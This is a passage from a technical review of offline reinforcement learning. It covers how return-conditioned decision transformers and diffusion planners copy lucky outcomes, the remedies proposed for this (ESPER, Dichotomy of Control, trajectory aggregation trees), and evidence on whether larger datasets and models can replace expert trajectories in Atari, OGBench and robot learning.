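Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose changing what the policy conditions on. They prove that a return-conditioned policy, or one conditioned on any other outcome, reliably achieves its target only if

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, outcome)

In words, knowing the outcome must give no extra information about how the environment's random events turned out. Returns fail this test whenever luck affects them. For example, if we know that a gamble earned 1, we also know that it paid off.

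Their method, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar behaviour:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into groups. A second network tries to predict each next state from the history, the action and the group. The sorting network's training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help to predict the next state. Without the first of these terms, it could simply put everything in one group.
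2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A decision transformer trains on the same trajectories, with these averages in place of the recorded returns.

In the success-or-failure example, the ideal groups are the two actions, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1. If the user asks for 0.9, the policy takes the good action every time, even though that action makes up only a tenth of the log. The remedy works by bringing back a value estimate, but one fitted to recorded returns without Bellman backups.

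Paster and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the simplest, one action always earns a reward of 1, and two gambles have negative average rewards. One of these gambles earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. After random data collection, a third of the attempts that earned 1 came from this gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses that gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17.

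The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from one that always plays on the right, a strategy that relies on the opponent failing to block. The third task is a shortened version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player earns 1 for building a 128 tile. Its data come from an expert and a random player. The best possible average return is 1 on every task.

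| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (0.2 in the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two Connect Four scores for the decision transformer, and the lower is more likely to be right because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. The lower score would put the decision transformer behind CQL on all three tasks. On 2048, training on all 5 million logged steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve its results, which fits the theory. The redesign by Wang and colleagues also did not improve results on 2048, so the network may not be the obstacle either.

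ESPER loses little performance in deterministic environments, where every trajectory can have its own group and the method becomes ordinary return conditioning. It averaged 64.2 across the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 62.7 for the decision transformer in the same tests. However, it needs a good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings.

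### Later remedies

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, identify further problems with ESPER. It checks its groups only against the next state, so it can miss luck that affects the reward but not the next state. It also still conditions on average return, so two very different behaviours with the same average get the same label, and the policy may mix them. Yang and colleagues also found a counterexample to ESPER's original proof. Paster and colleagues corrected the proof, and the guarantee now requires a policy with memory, although policies without memory worked about as well in practice.

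Yang and colleagues condition on a learned summary of the future, z, instead of a return. They train z to contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the action already provide. To act, the method samples many values of z, estimates the average return that followed each, and uses the best one. Suppose one action has a 1 per cent chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing, while another always earns 10. Conditioning on the highest return selects the first action, even though its average return is 1. If z describes only the agent's choices, the average return is 1 for the z that describes the first action and 10 for the z that describes the second, so the method chooses the second. Yang and colleagues report that their method performs much better than the decision transformer when rewards and transitions are highly random.

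They also explain why compressing the summary alone is not enough. Strong compression removes information about the agent's own future actions, while weak compression leaves in information about luck. Luck could also affect the latent plan transformer, which the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as replacing the return with a learned plan, because that plan can still encode luck unless something in the training removes it.

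RECAP's advantage labels partly fix this problem because they largely exclude the effect of luck later in the episode. But a poor action can still get a positive label if something lucky happens during the stretch of actions being judged.

None of these methods has become a standard part of decision transformers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists the copying of lucky trajectories as a fundamental limitation. The problem also appeared in practice when *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) trained decision transformers to route goods that leave storage in an unpredictable order. Models trained on data from good, deterministic dispatching rules outperformed those rules, but the throughput they achieved did not clearly correlate with the throughput requested. The paper also found, anecdotally, that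 random choices in the recorded actions did more harm than the random arrival of goods.

### Noise added after training

Bhargava and colleagues tested how well the decision transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning perform under disturbances. They took policies already trained on the D4RL locomotion data and added random noise with standard deviation σ to the chosen action with probability p at each step. Actions on these tasks range from −1 to 1.

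With medium-expert data and moderate noise (p = 0.25, σ = 0.25), all three methods lost a similar share of their scores. With medium-replay data and stronger noise (p = 0.5, σ = 0.5), CQL lost less than the other two. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that CQL is likely to be more robust as data get worse or randomness increases.

This experiment measures whether a policy can recover from a disturbance. It does not test the error in the gambling examples, because the training data came from deterministic tasks and so contained no lucky outcomes to copy. CQL may do better on medium-replay data because it learned more about how to act in unusual states, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

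### Diffusion planners under random dynamics

A guided diffusion planner can make the same mistake by planning as if the environment's random events will turn out well. Replanning after each step lets the agent respond when they do not, but only after it has taken the risky action.

How often this happens depends on the guidance. Diffuser weights plans by the exponential of their total reward. If one action gives a certain reward of 0.9 and the other a 10 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, ideal sampling would give them weights of e^0.9 = 2.46 and 0.1 × e + 0.9 = 1.17, so the planner would choose the safe action 68 per cent of the time. If the choice is between a certain 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100, the weights are e^10 and about 0.01 × e^100, so the planner would almost always choose the risky action. Decision Diffuser always conditions on the highest return, so in the ideal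 case it would choose the risky action in both examples.

Decision Diffuser's developers tested it on the task of pushing a block by applying torques to a robot's joints. At each of the 60 steps, a random action replaced the chosen one with probability p. They recorded a separate log of a million steps for each value of p, so in this experiment the training data did include the effects of chance. The table gives success rates as percentages.

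| p | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 55.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| 0.10 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.15 | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

Decision Diffuser's lead over CQL disappeared as randomness increased. Its developers attribute the decline to return conditioning, which cannot separate good actions from good luck. That may be part of the reason, but much of the decline probably came from the task becoming harder, because CQL, which does not condition on returns, also lost more than 40 per cent of its success rate. At p = 0.15, an episode contains nine random actions on average, and random torques seldom push a block to its goal. A task with frequent lucky successes would be a stricter test of return conditioning.

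HIQL's lead over the diffusion subgoal planner in the maze with random teleporters is some further evidence that chance favours value learning.

### Randomness in the planner itself

Diffusion planners also add randomness of their own. Each plan starts from random noise, so the same planner can produce a good plan and an impossible one from the same state. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Maze2D, a deterministic environment, five of 64 plans generated by Diffuser passed through walls.

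Their remedy needs no further training. It combines many plans in a tree, merging nearly identical states and giving more weight to states that occur in more plans. The agent heads for the next state with the most weight, discards the other branches and adds new plans at the next step. If each plan independently has a 10 per cent chance of a faulty next state, the chance that at least two out of three have one is 2.8 per cent.

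This raised Diffuser's average from 119.5 to 126.2 on Maze2D, from 77.5 to 81.3 on locomotion and from 51.4 to 60.2 on block stacking. It also allowed fewer denoising steps. On Hopper medium, the combined method scored 79.6 with six steps and 0.55 seconds per action, while the original Diffuser scored 74.3 with 20 steps and 1.68 seconds per action.

Combining plans into a tree does not correct for luck in the environment. Independent sampling errors tend to cancel out, but a bias towards lucky outcomes shifts every plan in the same direction. If guidance makes most plans include a winning gamble, the tree will give that gamble the most weight.

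## Whether more data and larger models replace expert trajectories

Language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computation. Decision transformers use the same kind of network, so researchers hoped for similar gains from large logs of any quality. But even a large log may contain few or no examples of the target return. If the behaviour policy achieves that return once in 1,000 attempts, a million trajectories contain about 1,000 examples, which may be plenty. If it does so once in a billion attempts, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a million trajectories contain none. In the earlier branching example, where coverage shrinks exponentially, every two steps added to the episode would require ten times as much data.

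A larger model does not change these counts. It may predict the logged data more accurately, but a model that perfectly predicted mediocre behaviour would predict good results only as often as that behaviour achieves them.

### Scaling a decision transformer on Atari

Bhargava and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the network on Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest and Pong. Five times as much data gave 2.5 times the average score, with reliable gains up to about 1.5 million steps. Adding layers, from 6 up to 64, made little difference or lowered the score. Increasing both did only slightly better than increasing the data alone.

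The extra data probably included more good games as well as more bad ones, though, because the Atari log records an online agent from its first attempts to its best. The test suggests that the decision transformer had too little data before, but not that poor trajectories can replace good ones.

### One model for 41 games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on 41 Atari games. For each game they used two complete training runs of a Q-learning agent, with 50 million steps in each, or 4.1 billion steps in all. They did not filter the log, so it ranges from beginners' play to expert play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the log itself averaged 101. (The averages here cover the middle half of the games, which limits the effect of extreme scores.)

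With so many games, no single target return makes sense. The model therefore predicts the return-to-go as well as the action. At each step it first outputs a probability P(R) for every possible return, which the sampling procedure then reweights:

P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

The procedure draws a return from this new distribution, and the model outputs an action to go with it. Lee and colleagues set κ to 10 and used returns from −20 to 100. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent to returns of 20, 50 and 80. With these settings, reweighting changes the probabilities to about 40, 53 and 7 per cent.

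This is the exponential weighting that Kumar, Peng and Levine derived in 2019, with β = 12, so it still cannot produce a return with zero probability. It can boost the highest return relative to the lowest by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion return would still come up at most once in about 45,000 draws.

The largest model scored 126 and beat a version without return tokens on 31 of the 41 games, so asking for expert play mattered. Scores rose steadily as the model grew from 10 million to 40 million to 200 million parameters. Bhargava and colleagues later found little benefit from larger networks, perhaps because they trained on far less data. Training on many games also helped the model learn five new ones from 1 per cent of the usual data, and larger models learned them better.

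Lee and colleagues then tested whether the poor play in the log was useful. They trained models with 40 million parameters on only the 10% of each game's trajectories with the highest returns. Behaviour cloning did better with these trajectories than with the full log. The decision transformer did better with the full log, and it then also beat behaviour cloning trained on the filtered trajectories. This differs from the tie between filtered cloning and decision transformers on locomotion and robot-arm data, and it supports the idea that a large model can learn about a game from poor play.

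But the full log includes every trajectory in the filtered one, so the experiment adds poor trajectories without removing the good ones. The full log is also about ten times larger, so some of the gain may come from quantity alone.

### Taking the expert play away

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) did test training without the good trajectories. It compared the multi-game decision transformer with an enlarged version of CQL on 40 of the games, using a near-optimal log that covers an agent's whole training and a sub-optimal log that keeps only the first 20 per cent, before the agent had become good.

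| Log | Steps | Average score in the log | Decision transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 2 billion | 93.5 | 111.8 | 114.1 |
| Sub-optimal | 400 million | 51 | 30.6 | 77.8 |

More data and a larger model did not make up for the decision transformer's lack of expert trajectories. When the training data included expert play, the decision transformer and the Q-network scored almost the same. Without expert play, the decision transformer scored below the average of its own training data, even though it had 10 million steps per game, 20 times as many as in the original Atari experiments. It also had 200 million parameters, compared with the Q-network's 80 million.

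Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues attribute Q-learning's lead to stitching. The scores don't prove this, since a method can also beat the average score in a log by copying the better games. The team ran each main experiment only once because of the cost, but a gap of 47 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues reported that CQL did not improve with size and blamed the instability of bootstrapping. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues later blamed the network instead. Both groups had evidence from Impala, a convolutional design common in reinforcement learning, and return-conditioned models built on Impala also got worse as they grew. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues switched to ResNets, a design from image recognition, and scaled the network's internal feature vector to length 1. They also trained the network to predict a probability distribution over returns instead of a single value.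 With a 101-layer network, this last change alone raised the median score from 59.5 to 98.9. With these changes, Q-learning improved steadily with size.

### A billion steps of undirected behaviour

Value learning has more trouble scaling when tasks are long. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four very hard OGBench tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Scripted controllers produced the data by making random moves, such as picking up a cube and putting it somewhere else. Each move is competent, but the moves were not chosen to reach the test goals.

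None of the four standard methods, which included IQL and behaviour cloning with a flow model (a close relative of a diffusion model), solved all four tasks. Performance often levelled off far below 100 per cent, and every method scored zero with the eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks but did not solve them.

Park and colleagues had checked that the same scripts gave enough data to solve versions with fewer objects, so they tested whether the length of the tasks was the cause. They built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states, in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning needs up to 4,096 backups to propagate a value through the lock, while a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before each estimate needs only 64. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well,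 but the ordinary version's estimates ended up much further from the true values, and a larger network hardly reduced the error.

Their remedy, SHARSA, combines generation with value estimates. A flow model proposes several subgoals, each a state some steps ahead, and a critic picks the one with the highest value. A cloned policy then moves the robot there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though they did not master them. More data did not always raise the score.

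SHARSA does not need complete expert trajectories, but Park and colleagues point out that it assumes the recorded behaviour is near-optimal over short segments. A billion steps of clumsy movement would not meet that condition. Diffuser and Decision Diffuser do not seem to have been tested at this scale, so the results of SHARSA and the flow-based cloning methods are the closest evidence of how diffusion planners would behave.

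### Making expert data by computer

Developers with a simulator can produce expert data instead of relying on a large log to contain some. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained one transformer on 9.3 billion steps from about 3,000 simulated environments, including games, robots and trading. For each environment, Kulak first trained agents with several standard algorithms, then removed every agent that had not clearly improved during training or that scored below 95 per cent of the best one.

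The log still contained the surviving agents' early, clumsy exploration. Kulak kept those states but replaced the recorded actions with the ones the fully trained agent would have chosen. The transformer therefore learned good actions for the situations a bad agent gets into, which ordinary expert trajectories seldom cover. This also addresses an old weakness of cloning, where one mistake leads to a state for which the model has no example to copy.

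The model has no target return, because each label is already the best its teacher could produce. It matched those teachers in about 1,000 environments and reached 80 per cent of their performance in more than 1,600. Performance rose substantially between 32 million and 308 million parameters and then seemed to level off at 736 million, although the largest model also trained with smaller batches. Generating the data took four servers 12 weeks, while training the main model took two servers six days.

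### Demonstration data in current robot learning

Robots have no perfect simulator to practise in, so their developers mostly collect demonstrations, now on a very large scale. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), from the robotics company Generalist AI, describes training on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The error in predicting the next action fell as a power law in the amount of data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. Success rates on real robots also rose, but the highest came from combining this general training with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

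The company's next model, GEN-1, needs much less robot data. Generalist AI reported in April 2026 that it had trained the model on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, then on about one hour of robot data per task. Across servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without the general training. Only part of this gain comes from the extra data, because GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning and other new techniques. Scale has greatly reduced the need for expert trajectories from robots here, but the model still learns from recordings of people doing things they do well.

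Policies trained on smaller datasets can still compete with more general models on narrow tasks. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) used 23 hours of human demonstrations to train policies for picking up objects and for opening and closing doors and drawers. By specifying where to make contact instead of using a written instruction, the method outperformed π0.5, a much more general model, in unfamiliar scenes.

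More demonstrations can make up for less skilled operators, up to a point. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned Robomimic demonstrations of the Square task. To reach the same success rate within a 25-second limit, they needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the least skilled pair of operators as from the most skilled pair. That is a modest increase, but all these operators completed the task.

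The source of the data can matter more than the amount. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations of the Square task succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time. With 950 demonstrations generated by a program called MimicGen, the success rate was 62.3 per cent, and doubling the generated data to 1,900 did not help.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a study of robot imitation in which performance in new settings kept improving as the number of training environments and objects grew. Adding demonstrations in environments already in the data stopped helping beyond a threshold. The survey also finds no dependable link yet between lower prediction error and success on a real robot, so power laws in prediction error call for caution.

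Choosing demonstrations by how skilful they look can make the trained policy worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Cupid, a method that selects demonstrations by their estimated effect on the trained policy's success. In tests on mixed data, Cupid produced better policies than the alternatives, even though it kept some demonstrations that looked worse. Filtering by apparent quality also helped on mixed data, but it reduced performance on a task where the policy learned a fragile strategy from the better-looking demonstrations.

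The other option is to keep all the data and label it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of earlier advantage-conditioned robot policies. During training, its 5-billion-parameter model receives each episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. At test time, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast episode. This is a form of return conditioning in which human ratings replace most of the return.

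Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent, and on all of them. As worse demonstrations were added, performance kept improving with the labels but could decline without them. Every dataset contained the best demonstrations, as in the Atari experiment by Lee and colleagues. The full training data also included attempts by specialist policies that had already become good at particular tasks through reinforcement learning.

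In a separate test, removing the most varied 20 per cent of the robot data reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20 per cent did.

Larger models and more varied data therefore improve generalisation, both to new states and tasks and between good and bad examples of the same task. They also make it possible to use poor trajectories that would hurt a smaller model. But more recordings of the same mediocre policy do not increase return coverage, and no experiment here shows a return-conditioned model reaching expert level from such recordings alone. Large robot datasets mostly avoid this problem because their developers add new people, new tasks and better-trained policies as the datasets grow, which changes the behaviour policy as well as the amount of data.
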